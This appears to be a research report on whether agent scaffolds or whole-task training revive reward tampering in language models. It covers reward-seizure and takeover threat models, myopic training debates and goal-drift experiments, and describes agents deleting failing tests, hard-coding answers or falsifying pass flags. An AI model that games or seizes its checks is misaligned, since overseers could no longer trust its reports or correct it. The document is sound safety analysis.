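# Whether Building Autonomous Agents from Short-Horizon Models Brings Back the Incentive to Tamper with Reward

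## What is reward tampering, and what does it mean to build an agent out of a language model?

Reward tampering is behaviour in which an AI system interferes with the mechanism that scores its work, so that the score goes up whether or not the work improves. The concern arose in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial which actions earn it a high score. A program that plans far ahead to raise its score can do so by taking control of the scoring. Language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, seemed safer because that training does not require them to plan for a later score. But developers now run language models in long loops, with tools and with notes that carry over from one step to the next. Many developers also train them on whole tasks and reward the final result. It is not obvious whether either practice brings the problem back.

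### Reward, and two ways of tampering with it

In reinforcement learning an agent (the program that acts) takes an action, the world changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Its job is to choose actions that make the rewards add up to as much as possible. The stretch over which they add up is an episode: one game of chess, say, or one attempt at fixing a bug. The agent's horizon is the number of future steps that count when it chooses. With a horizon of *h*, an agent at step *t* picks the action with the highest expected value of

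*R*(*t*+1) + *R*(*t*+2) + … + *R*(*t*+*h*)

With *h* = 1, only the next reward counts. An agent with a short horizon can still have a long memory. The safety researcher Michael Cohen explains in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* that an agent can learn from its entire history and still optimize only for the current episode.

In this report, a check is any mechanism that produces the reward, such as a test suite, a second model that grades the first, or a person clicking on a rating. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the check's output. A standard agent maximises the observed reward.

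Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would reject. Often the agent exploits what the check that determines its reward happens to measure, without changing the check. Cohen mentions a boat-racing video game in which the agent ignored the race and went after the items that scored points. Reward tampering is the narrower case in which the agent changes the check itself or the information that reaches it.

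Everitt and colleagues divide tampering in two, and they illustrate both halves with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds about. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area. The reward at each step is

*R* = *a* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *b* × (rocks in the goal area)

where *a* and *b* are each +1 or −1. The designer intends *a* = +1 and *b* = −1, but the program starts with the signs the wrong way round, so that rocks pay. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects them. However, *a* and *b* also have tiles of their own on the grid, and stepping on a tile flips the sign. The best policy for an agent that maximises observed reward is to set both to +1 and then bring in everything, rocks and diamonds alike. That is tampering with the reward function, the rule that turns information into a number. It includes rewriting the rule, and it also includes dodging or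 corrupting the feedback that would have put the rule right.

In another version of the grid, the reward function stays fixed, but the agent can tamper with its inputs. The reward function counts diamonds in the agent's view of the goal area, which takes in only four tiles, and the agent can add a fake diamond to that view by visiting a certain tile. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent scores most by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. A self-driving car would be doing the same thing if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to "arrive" without moving. This second kind of tampering overlaps with ordinary hacking, and Everitt and colleagues class it as a way of gaming the reward function by giving it false information.

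Nobody can identify tampering from behaviour alone, because it also depends on which part of the world counts as the check and which ways of influencing it the designer considers legitimate. Walking up to the user, for example, also changes the reward function, but the designer wants the agent to do that. Similarly, editing a test file is tampering if the agent's job was to make the program pass the tests, but not if its job was to repair them.

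Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it is able to do so and the event raises its observed reward. This definition doesn't depend on what the agent feels or wants. Their method, which traces cause and effect through diagrams, can show that an agent lacks such a goal but cannot prove that it has one, so they conclude only that a standard agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper. They model an agent that keeps learning while it acts in the world. They expect many of the results to carry over to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but they leave the details open. Language models mostly belong to this second group, since people use them after their training ends.

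### Why an advanced agent might seize its own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, go further and argue that a sufficiently advanced agent probably would intervene. They start by assuming that the designer has chosen the right goal and can measure it perfectly. Suppose a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The natural plan is to point a camera at the box, read the number with software, and pass the result to an agent as its reward. Unlike a chess program, which is given the rules of chess, the agent has no rules for the real world, so it must learn from experience how its actions change the number.

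Two hypotheses fit that experience. The first is that reward equals the number on the box, so the way to earn more is to improve the world. Cohen calls this the distal model, because the box is some distance from the agent's own computation. The second, the proximal model, is that reward equals the number the camera reads. The two numbers have always agreed as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, so past experience gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis.

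The agent can test the two models by holding a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the lens. The reward then follows the number on the paper, which rules out the distal model but not the proximal one. Any experiment that distinguished the two models would have the same result, because everything the agent learns about its reward arrives through the same channel. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied its designers, and, as Cohen, Hutter and Osborne write, "no observation can refute that".

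One of the podcast's hosts suggested holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that telling the agent this would require another signal, such as a button, and that the proximal model could include the button by treating reward as whatever the camera records while nobody is pressing it. The fix therefore makes the unwanted hypothesis a little more complicated without contradicting it. Enough such complications might lead an agent to disregard the hypothesis from the start, and Cohen would like to see someone work on that.

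An agent that accepts the proximal model and has a long horizon does best by taking and keeping control of what the camera sees. Just putting paper over the lens would fail, because people would notice and switch the agent off. The agent also never reaches a point where it has done enough to protect its control. In Cohen's example, it would still act to cut the chance of losing its maximal reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million. It would defend the camera with energy that people would like to use to grow food.

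Six assumptions carry the argument from the box to this conclusion.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. An agent that had to play a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 tries at each, could hardly excel otherwise.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth. Cohen has designed an agent that breaks this assumption, a pessimist that judges each plan by the worst result its plausible models allow.
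3. It does not begin by regarding the distal model as vastly more plausible. For a program that only plays chess this probably fails, because "winning brings reward" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth that simulates chess games.
4. An experiment that separates the two models costs little compared with what the agent stands to gain.
5. Some course of action that secures the reward exists. Cohen thinks one probably does if the agent has a rich enough set of actions. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) sets out a design meant to defeat this assumption, which shuts the agent and its human operator in one room for the length of each episode.
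6. A more capable agent beats a less capable one in a contest, if winning is possible at all. Here people are the less capable side.

The third assumption is the most doubtful for language models. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing starts a task with strong expectations about its purpose, and these might strongly favour the distal model. The training might also make the proximal model easier to think of, since human writing often mentions cameras, computers and cheating. The hosts put a different objection to Cohen, which they attribute to the researcher Alex Turner among others. It is that training by reward selects certain behaviour without giving the agent any interest in reward itself.

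Cohen confines the argument to very advanced agents. He doubts that it works for less advanced ones, because people would shut them off at the first sign of trouble. But that reason applies only to agents with a long horizon. An agent whose episode ends as soon as the tests pass loses nothing if somebody objects the next morning, so it may have an incentive to tamper in small, clumsy ways that a long-term planner would avoid.

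Cohen and colleagues discuss five possible ways to avoid the problem, including a short horizon and imitation of people, and describe their "biggest concerns" with them. A short horizon, or myopia, undermines the fourth assumption because an experiment uses up too much of the time the agent cares about. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he is nervous about the temptation to lengthen the horizon. If a clock marks the end of the agent's hour and the agent could break the clock, the safe length depends on how long it takes to break the clock, which may be much less than the time it takes to take over the world. He likes imitation best and would be happy if nobody went beyond it, but copying people leads to roughly human ability, and he expects some developers to want more.

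### Turning a language model into an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. One run of the model on one prompt is a call. To build an agent that can repair software, developers wrap the model in a scaffold, an ordinary program that calls the model, gives it tools and memory, and acts on its output. Engineers often call the scaffold a harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* defines the harness as the loop that calls the company's model, Claude, and passes on Claude's requests to use tools.

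Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives a typical task, in which a user asks for a fix to a bug in the login module. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a note of which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request. It then calls the model, which returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. In this case, the model requests to read some files. The scaffold reads them, appends their contents to the prompt and calls the model again, which returns a command to run the tests. Suppose two of them fail. The scaffold appends the failure report and makes another call. The model returns an edit to the code, which the scaffold applies. After one more call, the scaffold runs the tests again, and they pass.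 The loop ends when the model returns a message to the user without requesting a tool. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool uses.

The model does not change between calls. Codex sends the whole conversation each time, so the server doesn't need to store anything between calls. When the conversation nears the model's input limit, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter substitute.

On longer jobs, files carry information from one session to the next. Anthropic describes a memory tool that lets Claude write notes for a later session to read. In the login example, the note might record that the bug is fixed and that the password-reset page comes next, and the next call would start from there. A page from AI Engineer (2026), a developers' conference, describes a fuller version for big projects, with a progress file and a list of features, each flagged as passing or failing its tests.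 Anthropic has also built whole applications with a planner, a generator and an evaluator working in turn over several hours, with one agent checking another's work.

In the login example, the test suite is the check, and the share of tests that pass can serve as the reward. The agent can raise that share by fixing the bug. It can also write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, which is reward hacking but leaves the check alone. If it deletes the failing tests, it tampers with the reward function, and if it falsifies the data that the tests read, it tampers with the inputs. A flag in a notes file that marks a feature as passing is even easier to change. In terms of Cohen's box and camera, working software corresponds to the number on the box, and the test report to the number the camera records. But the agent can alter the test report without taking over the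 world. OpenAI's engineers use Codex to write tests, among other jobs, so the agent often needs permission to edit the files used to score it.

### Two claims about where the incentive comes from

Someone who expects such agents to tamper may have either of two things in mind.

One view is that the loop alone restores the incentive to tamper. The scaffold feeds back test results, keeps notes and continues until the tests pass, so on this view the whole system pursues a score over hundreds of steps, even though each call only answers the prompt in front of it, and whatever the system's parts learned to do in training. But it is hard to say whose reward that score is. The model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while the agent works, so a passing test reinforces nothing and only adds text to the prompt. If the loop does create an incentive, it must come from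 the wording of the task or from the scaffold's rules about what to keep and when to stop.

The other claim is that the problem comes from end-to-end training, meaning reinforcement learning on whole multi-step tasks, in which the final result reinforces every earlier step. Suppose the agent deletes a failing test at step 40 of a practice run and collects full reward at step 60. Training then makes the deletion more likely, along with everything else the agent did in that run. The horizon of such training is the entire episode, which brings the agent much closer to the ones that Everitt and Cohen analyse. Someone who holds this view can still think short-horizon models were a safe idea, since on this view developers who train on whole tasks have abandoned it. The claim leaves open whether the model would then pursue reward for its own sake or only pick up habits that happened to be rewarded.

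The two claims predict different things. If the loop is enough to cause tampering, a model with no training on whole tasks should begin to tamper once a scaffold gives it a score, a memory and the chance to try again. If tampering depends on end-to-end training, then of two models in the same scaffold, the one with more of that training should tamper more. A commercial coding agent that deletes a test does not show which claim is right, because it may well have both the scaffold and the training.

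## Why would a short-horizon or imitation-trained model leave its reward alone?

Both claims assume that a short-horizon model had little incentive to tamper before anyone put it in a loop or trained it on whole tasks. Researchers give different reasons for this depending on the model. Myopic training reinforces an action only by the reward for that step, so it doesn't reinforce an action for reward that comes later. An imitation-trained model learns to predict what people would write or do, and people rarely seize control.

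### The one-step objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare myopic training with the ordinary kind. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour with the highest expected value of

*R*(*t*+1) + γ*R*(*t*+2) + γ²*R*(*t*+3) + …

up to the end of the episode. Myopic training looks for the behaviour with the highest expected value of

*R*(*t*+1)

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much weight later rewards get. Setting it to 0 turns the first objective into the second.

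Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.6 for each step of honest work. It could instead spend one step altering the check, which earns 0 for that step and 1 for every step afterwards. Over *h* steps, honest work earns 0.6*h* and altering the check earns *h* − 1.

| Steps that count | Honest work | Altering the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

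Honest work earns more reward over one or two steps, and tampering earns more over three or more. If the work has no fixed end, the discounted total is 0.6/(1 − γ) for honest work and γ/(1 − γ) for tampering, so tampering earns more once γ is above 0.6. An agent with γ = 0.6 is still quite short-sighted, since it values a reward five steps later at less than a tenth of a reward now.

Tampering that takes longer to set up needs a longer horizon. If altering the check takes *k* steps, tampering beats honest work only when *h* is more than 2.5*k*, so an agent that needs ten steps to prepare must look more than 25 steps ahead. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he had a hard time imagining an agent with a one-hour horizon trying to take over the world, but editing a test file takes far less time.

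Farquhar and colleagues state the general point as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score better by setting that quantity directly. When a one-step agent acts, it has such an incentive over the current reward but not over any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary agent has one over all of them. This protection doesn't depend on anybody noticing the tampering. Training gives the one-step agent no reason to rig a later check, even if it knows exactly how.

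An agent that pursued only the next reward would be useless for most long jobs, because it would never do preparatory work that earns nothing right away. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add an approval reward, an overseer's estimate of how useful each step will turn out to be. The agent still optimizes one step at a time, and the foresight comes from the overseer. In the example, an overseer who sees the agent altering the check can give that step a low score, however much reward the altered check would have produced later. In their experiments, this kind of training prevented multi-step hacks that ordinary training produced.

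### Predicting what a person would do

No person has ever gained control over all of humanity, so Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a model imitating people would be making an egregious prediction error if it did. Better predictors should make such errors less often, so an imitator becomes safer as it becomes more capable, whereas a far-sighted reward maximiser becomes more dangerous.

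Several writers have argued that something inside a good imitator might pursue aims of its own. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a model that can predict people who plan must contain machinery for planning, and that machinery would discover the advantages of seizing control. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. To predict what a computer manufacturer will do, the model might work out which emails the manufacturer would send, but working this out doesn't send them.

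David Krueger worries that a learner might settle on the rule "achieve this as well as possible" because it is simpler than "achieve this as a person would". But the learner has to fit all of its data, and even the most painstaking human work looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee a result.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues describe a model with a long-term goal that behaves well in training only so that it can act on the goal later. They wrote about reinforcement learning, but many people apply the argument to imitators too. Cohen and Hutter answer that in such a model one part would do the predicting, and the scheming part would only approve the result. Approving the result takes no intelligence, so training should repurpose the scheming part for something more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive.

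The replies to Yudkowsky and Krueger seem to me strong as answers to a fear of extinction.

They do much less to rule out ordinary cheating, because people cheat. Programmers sometimes switch off failing tests or write code to fit the examples they expect a grader to use. A model that predicts programmers well should do these things about as often as programmers do in the same situation.

Gwern Branwen has suggested that a model might mistake its own recent output for the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human author knows how to take over the world, so a model that imitates them could not write a plan that works. But any author who can program knows how to delete a test. If a prompt reads like a story about a program that cheats, an imitator could continue it with cheating that works.

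Imitators also make mistakes, especially in unfamiliar situations. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that a good predictor in a new situation cannot rule out everything a person would never do, so it has to give some of those actions a real probability. This matters more when developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. They usually penalize it for straying from the original imitator, but the penalty is mild for any action the imitator gave some probability.

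Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that, for an idealised predictor, some policy earns close to the maximum reward after any unprecedented event while incurring only a limited total penalty. The limit depends mainly on how short a description the goal and the event need. It rises only very slowly with more training data, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. They also trained a language model, Mixtral, with reinforcement learning and found that it exploited the same weakness. They call the results bad but not catastrophic.

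Small errors add up over a long run. If a model has a 0.1% chance at each step of doing something no person would do, the chance that it does so at least once in 500 steps is about 39%. The first odd step also makes the next situation less like the training data. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, warn that one mistake during learning can lead to completely different events. They designed an imitator that asks the person it is copying for help when it is unsure. They prove an upper limit on how likely this imitator is to cause any event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout. Its requests also quickly become rarer. But nobody can compute the exact version, so a practical system would need an approximation.

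### Tampering that pays at once

Myopia doesn't prevent tampering if the check runs right after the agent alters it. In the example, altering the check would then earn a reward of 1 in the same step, compared with 0.6 for honest work, so the one-step agent would alter it. Ordinary reward hacking can also happen in one step, and Farquhar and colleagues give the example of hard-coding test answers.

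Their theorem also leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the current approval reward, for instance by misleading the person who gives it. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives an extreme example, in which an agent that maximises approval has an incentive to change the overseer's brain chemistry. This incentive would disappear if the overseer judged actions from a position the agent could not influence, but the overseer has to learn something about an action to judge it, and the agent could influence the overseer through that information.

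Much therefore depends on what developers count as a step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the agent receives a reward or a response from its surroundings that it could act on. They advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. A developer who treated a whole coding session as one step and gave it a single score would be training on whole tasks again.

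### Does one-step training produce a short-sighted model?

Myopic training does not necessarily produce a myopic model. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models learn to predict one word at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. An approval reward also encourages foresight, since the agent has to work out which actions an overseer will expect to be useful later.

The researcher Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic, goes further and doubts that myopic training has any clear safety benefit. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then acts as well as possible. The same behaviour is best for an agent trained in the ordinary way on the rewards and for an agent trained one step at a time with *Q* as its reward. With three steps left in the example, *Q* is 1.8 for honest work and 2.0 for altering the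 check, so the one-step agent alters the check despite its short horizon.

The conversion also works in reverse. If *M*(*s*, *a*) is any approval score, ordinary training recommends the same behaviour when the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is

*R* = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ × (the highest *M* available in *s′*)

Suppose an overseer gives 0.6 for honest work, and 0 for altering the check and for everything after it. With γ = 0.9, the matching reward for each honest step is 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.06. Those rewards add up to 0.6 over an endless run, while tampering earns nothing, so a far-sighted agent would work honestly too. In both directions, the source of the scores matters more than the horizon. But one can convert even random approval scores this way, so the equivalence does not prove that approval is as dangerous as reward in practice.

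Ngo limits the equivalence to cases where the agent cannot influence its own training. If the agent can raise the rewards of later steps, ordinary training reinforces the actions that lead to those higher rewards, while myopic training does not. Ngo doubts that this difference matters much, because an agent is unlikely to stumble on a way to rewrite its training code if developers take basic precautions, and one that did rewrite it would probably have already intended to. This is plausible for training code, but a coding agent can easily stumble on a test file in its working folder.

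Ngo also argues that a one-step agent could manipulate its overseer over many steps. For example, an agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time, with a plan for the book that includes propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and the predicted propaganda may persuade the overseer. Ngo thinks that predictions too vague to have this effect will also be too vague for training an agent on difficult work. An overseer teaching an agent to build a rocket, for instance, would have to foresee which nuts and bolts the agent will need months later.

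Rohin Shah, *MONA*'s senior author, agrees with Ngo that myopic training probably won't produce myopic thinking. He defends the training by arguing that small mistakes in a reward can encourage disastrous behaviour, while small mistakes in approval probably won't. For example, nobody watching the boat-racing agent would have approved of what it did. Ngo replies that an overseer who watched that closely could correct an ordinary reward too. They mainly disagree about whether people can judge an action without estimating how good its consequences will be. Shah hopes that AI-assisted overseers will know more than the agents they train, and so will have other ways to judge.

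Shah also suggested at the time that an overseer could watch a whole run before approving each action in it. Ngo objected that this would reinforce every step of a successful manipulation, just as ordinary training does. *MONA* now rules the practice out by requiring that approval not depend on what the action actually led to. Farquhar and colleagues found that hacking returned when approval did depend on outcomes, so Ngo was right on this point. The restriction also has the drawback he named, which is that the agent cannot learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise.

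Hubinger replies to Ngo that the argument about manipulation doesn't apply to imitation. Training scores an imitator's action only by how far it is from what the overseer would have done, not by its predicted consequences, so winning the overseer over gains the imitator nothing. Hubinger accepts that a capable imitator would have to understand long-term planning to copy people who plan. He hopes for a model that uses this understanding only to make its next output a good copy, and he thinks the hardest part is getting training to produce one. A model that had instead adopted the overseer's goals might produce the same outputs in training.

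### Could short-sighted copies cooperate?

A model that gives no weight to later steps might still give up reward now to avoid a larger loss later. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a game in which an agent can press a button to gain 1 in the current episode, but the agent in the next episode then loses 10. An agent that counts only its own episode should press, unless it knows that the agents before and after it are copies that reason exactly as it does. In that case, if it presses, its predecessor almost certainly pressed too, so it can expect 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor almost certainly refrained too, so it can expect 0. It should therefore refrain, even though it gives no weight to the next episode. Decision theorists call this reasoning superrationality.

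Expecting its copies to choose as it does could also lead an agent to tamper. Suppose that altering the check earns nothing now, adds 1 to the next step's reward and then wears off, while honest work earns 0.6 now. An agent that treats its predecessor's choice as settled will work honestly, because that adds 0.6 to whatever it has inherited. An agent that expects its predecessor to have made the same choice will tamper, because each copy gets 1 if they all tamper and only 0.6 if they are all honest. The argument is weaker when the agent can read what its predecessor did in a notes file, because it no longer has to infer that choice from its own.

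Uncertainty about the time can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 reward from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know the current step should not press it if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that step 1,000 has passed. *Open Problems with Myopia* applies this argument to an agent that cannot tell whether it is still in training.

One proposed remedy is a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which an agent never cooperates with its copies and never doubts which step it is at. Ordinary reinforcement may already encourage this behavior. A later comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that reinforcing single actions teaches reward-seekers to act against their copies, if training includes such situations. In the button game, pressing earns 1 more than refraining, whatever the predecessor did. Selection among whole agents could have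 the opposite effect, because a group of copies that all refrain outscores a group that all press.

An imitation-trained model doesn't need such reasoning to work towards a later step. The people it learned from write notes for the next day and finish jobs that they or others started, and a model that predicts them well will do the same.

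## Can a loop of short-sighted calls pursue a distant goal, and is that goal its reward?

The claim that a loop alone restores the incentive to tamper depends on two conditions. Short-sighted calls must be able to combine into a system that pursues a goal many steps away, and that goal must be the system's reward, a number it could raise by interfering with the check. The first can be true without the second, since a loop might finish a month's work without pursuing any number.

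### A predictor inside a loop

Suppose a model is trained to make predictions, and its reward for each one depends only on how accurate it is, not on later events. A programmer then puts this model in a loop. At every step, the loop lists the available options, asks the model how much reward the system will have collected by the end if it takes each one, and carries out the option with the highest predicted reward.

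In the earlier example, honest work earns 0.6 per step, while altering the check earns nothing for one step and 1 for every step afterwards. With ten steps left, the model predicts a total of 9.0 if the loop alters the check now. If the loop works honestly now, the model predicts 8.6, because it predicts that the loop will alter the check one step later. So the loop alters the check now, although no call gains anything from this, since each one has only answered a question correctly.

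The same model behaves differently in a loop that asks something else. (The percentages in the table are invented.)

| Question about each option, with ten steps left | Honest work | Altering the check | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much reward will this step bring? | 0.6 | 0 | Works honestly |
| How much reward will there be after ten steps? | 8.6 | 9.0 | Alters the check |
| How likely is a careful engineer to do this next? | 99% | 1% | Nearly always works honestly |

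The loop's horizon therefore depends on the question the model is asked and the rule for acting on its answer, and the model only has to be able to answer the question.

A loop that asks what a careful engineer would do next can finish long jobs too, since engineers plan ahead. But it picks options by how closely they resemble the engineer's work, so a higher final reward favours an option only if it would have swayed the engineer. If the loop samples answers in proportion to their percentages, it still has about a 10% chance of altering the check at some point in ten steps, but it never does so if it always takes the most likely answer.

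A loop could plan far ahead even if its model could predict only one step at a time. The scaffold can prompt the model to predict the result of each option, feed each predicted situation back in as the next prompt, and add up the predicted rewards. With two options at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 possible plans, and about 2,000 calls cover them all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has similarly described a system that only produces plans as "only one line of outer shell command away from being a Big Scary Thing". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who quotes the remark in the report *Scheming AIs*, agrees that people could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. But Carlsmith adds that the wrong command can make lots of things dangerous, and that a system doesn't necessarily raise all the concerns of what people could turn it into. That is fair, but a developer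 might write the command in this example, "Do whatever gets the best test results", without a second thought.

The loop tampers only if the model can predict that tampering works. In Cohen's example of the box and camera, "which option ends with the highest score?" could refer to the number on the box or the number the camera reads. A model that has learned to predict the recorded number must account for paper over the lens, or its predictions will be wrong. A language model that interprets the question as being about the quality of the work might give the honest answer, even though it can also predict what would fool the camera.

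The loop can alter the check even if the model isn't trying to influence the loop. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, worries about AI advisers that learn to manipulate their clients, and proposes judging advice by how well things would go if the client took it. An adviser judged this way gains nothing by making the client more likely to accept. The predictor already meets this standard because it only reports what would follow from each option, yet the loop still alters the check. Drexler acknowledges that, even with his proposal, avoiding this problem depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed.

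### How a goal lasts from one call to the next

Whatever the model works out in one call is lost unless the scaffold saves it. A goal therefore lasts across calls either as text that later calls read or as a rule in the scaffold's code. Carlsmith suggests thinking of a short-term AI that advises on a long project as "a succession of distinct agents". They are like nurses on successive shifts who work from the same patient's chart.

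*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, separates three properties that people often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can take in at once, and whether the system keeps information from one step or session to the next. It also reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. So someone who inspects only the model can't tell how far ahead the whole system reaches.

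*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, describes an early example, Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is a program that calls the language model GPT-3.5. The model can't remember events from one hour to the next on its own, so the program keeps a text description of the resident's job, relationships and goals, and adds whatever the resident observes to a list of memories. It prompts the model to rate how important each memory is, picks out the relevant ones, and prompts the model for a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running for local office and spent the day asking people for their votes. By evening the whole town was discussing Sam's chances.

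*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two devices that current systems commonly add to the loop: a planning step that breaks the goal into subgoals, and a verification step that tests whether the goals have been met before the agent may declare the job finished. If they haven't, the scaffold sends the agent back to work. Because the scaffold enforces this check, the system keeps working towards the goal even if no call retains any information about what the goal was for.

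Subgoals can also leave out a task's purpose. Suppose the plan for the login bug contains the line "get the login test passing", and a later call receives that line without the sentence explaining that users can't log in. Deleting the test would then satisfy every instruction in that call. So a system with no tendency to pursue scores can end up with a score as its goal just because a planner summarized the task as passing a test.

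### How well loops hold a goal

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep to the goal they start with. The agents managed a portfolio for an imaginary investment firm, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Each available stock was either profitable or clean, but not both. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news stories and emails that encouraged it to pursue the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The drift score was 0 if the agent invested as it did without this pressure, and could rise to 1.

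All four models drifted. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, their scores ended up between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling the agent more firmly that profit was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift.

In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue profit for a while so that it could cut emissions later, and then to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted badly after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, including some where the temporary phase lasted about 90,000 tokens (the word fragments models read). But in the hardest setting, it often failed to sell the wrong stocks it already held.

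Arike and colleagues also tested what causes the drift. When they replaced the history of the temporary phase with one meaningless word repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. Agents seem to copy the pattern of their past behavior. Most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant, so it is only suggestive.

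In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with models from 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode on, usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it.

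The agent could not tamper with a check in either experiment, so the results are evidence only about far-sightedness. They do show that loops can hold a goal for long enough to tamper in small ways. In the numerical example, tampering is worthwhile over as few as three steps, and 2025 models held a goal for 30 steps under pressure. A plan to capture a well-guarded check over thousands of steps would be more vulnerable to goal drift. But the test ended at 30 steps, and nobody has shown that these models would fail soon afterwards.

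Drift could also make tampering more likely. If an early call deletes a test, the deletion will be in the history given to later calls, which may treat it as normal practice for the job. A capable model could copy the behavior from a weaker one that worked on the project earlier. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, drift is hard to catch as it happens because it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions". An example would be an agent that loosens one test, then skips another, then removes a third.

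### When is the goal a reward?

A loop that works steadily towards a goal has an incentive to tamper with its check only if three conditions hold.

1. The loop selects for a score. Some part of the scaffold keeps an output, tries again or stops because of what the check reports.
2. The loop can affect whatever produces the score, including the information that reaches it.
3. The selection takes that effect into account.

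The last condition is the easiest to overlook. A loop can meet it by prediction, as the predictor loop does. It can also meet it without foresight, through trial and error, if it runs the altered check and keeps whatever scores best.

Suppose the predictor loop instead predicts how each plan would score under the check as it stands today. A plan that alters the check then scores zero for one step and at most 0.6 for each of the other nine, for a total of at most 5.4, compared with 6.0 for honest work. The loop still selects plans by score and can still alter the check, but doing so no longer raises the score.

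This is the control incentive that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe, applied to a whole program instead of a trained model. The score is the loop's reward because the loop uses it to measure success, though the individual calls may have no incentive to raise it.

An ordinary chat assistant fails the first condition. It answers a message and waits, and no program compares its replies by score during the conversation. A user who regenerates an answer until one pleases them does select for approval, and because flattery can win approval, this creates a weak incentive to mislead. The developer may also collect ratings for later training, but those affect only a future model.

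A chat assistant trained on short conversations may still pay attention to the distant future. Carlsmith notes that its developers want it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. So concern about what happens in ten years is not evidence that a system is pursuing reward.

A coding agent told to make the tests pass can easily meet all three conditions. Its scaffold calls the model repeatedly until the tests pass, which selects for a passing result even if nobody adds up a total. The agent can write to the folder that holds the tests. The scaffold runs whatever tests it finds there, so deleting a failing test removes the failure. A developer could remove the incentive without changing the model by scoring the work with a clean copy of the tests.

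Even if the loop creates an incentive to tamper, the agent may not do so, because the scaffold can only keep what the model proposes. If the model never proposes deleting a test, the scaffold cannot select that change. The wording of the task also matters, because every call includes the instruction to make the tests pass. A model that takes this literally may propose deleting a test on its first attempt, before the scaffold has selected anything.

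### Goals in words

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents like those in Smallville should be much easier to keep safe than agents trained by reinforcement learning. An experimenter who wanted a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the robot learned to flip the red brick over. Someone using a language agent can write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model won't interpret that as a request to flip the brick. In the boat-racing game, a language agent told to win would have no reason to chase points.

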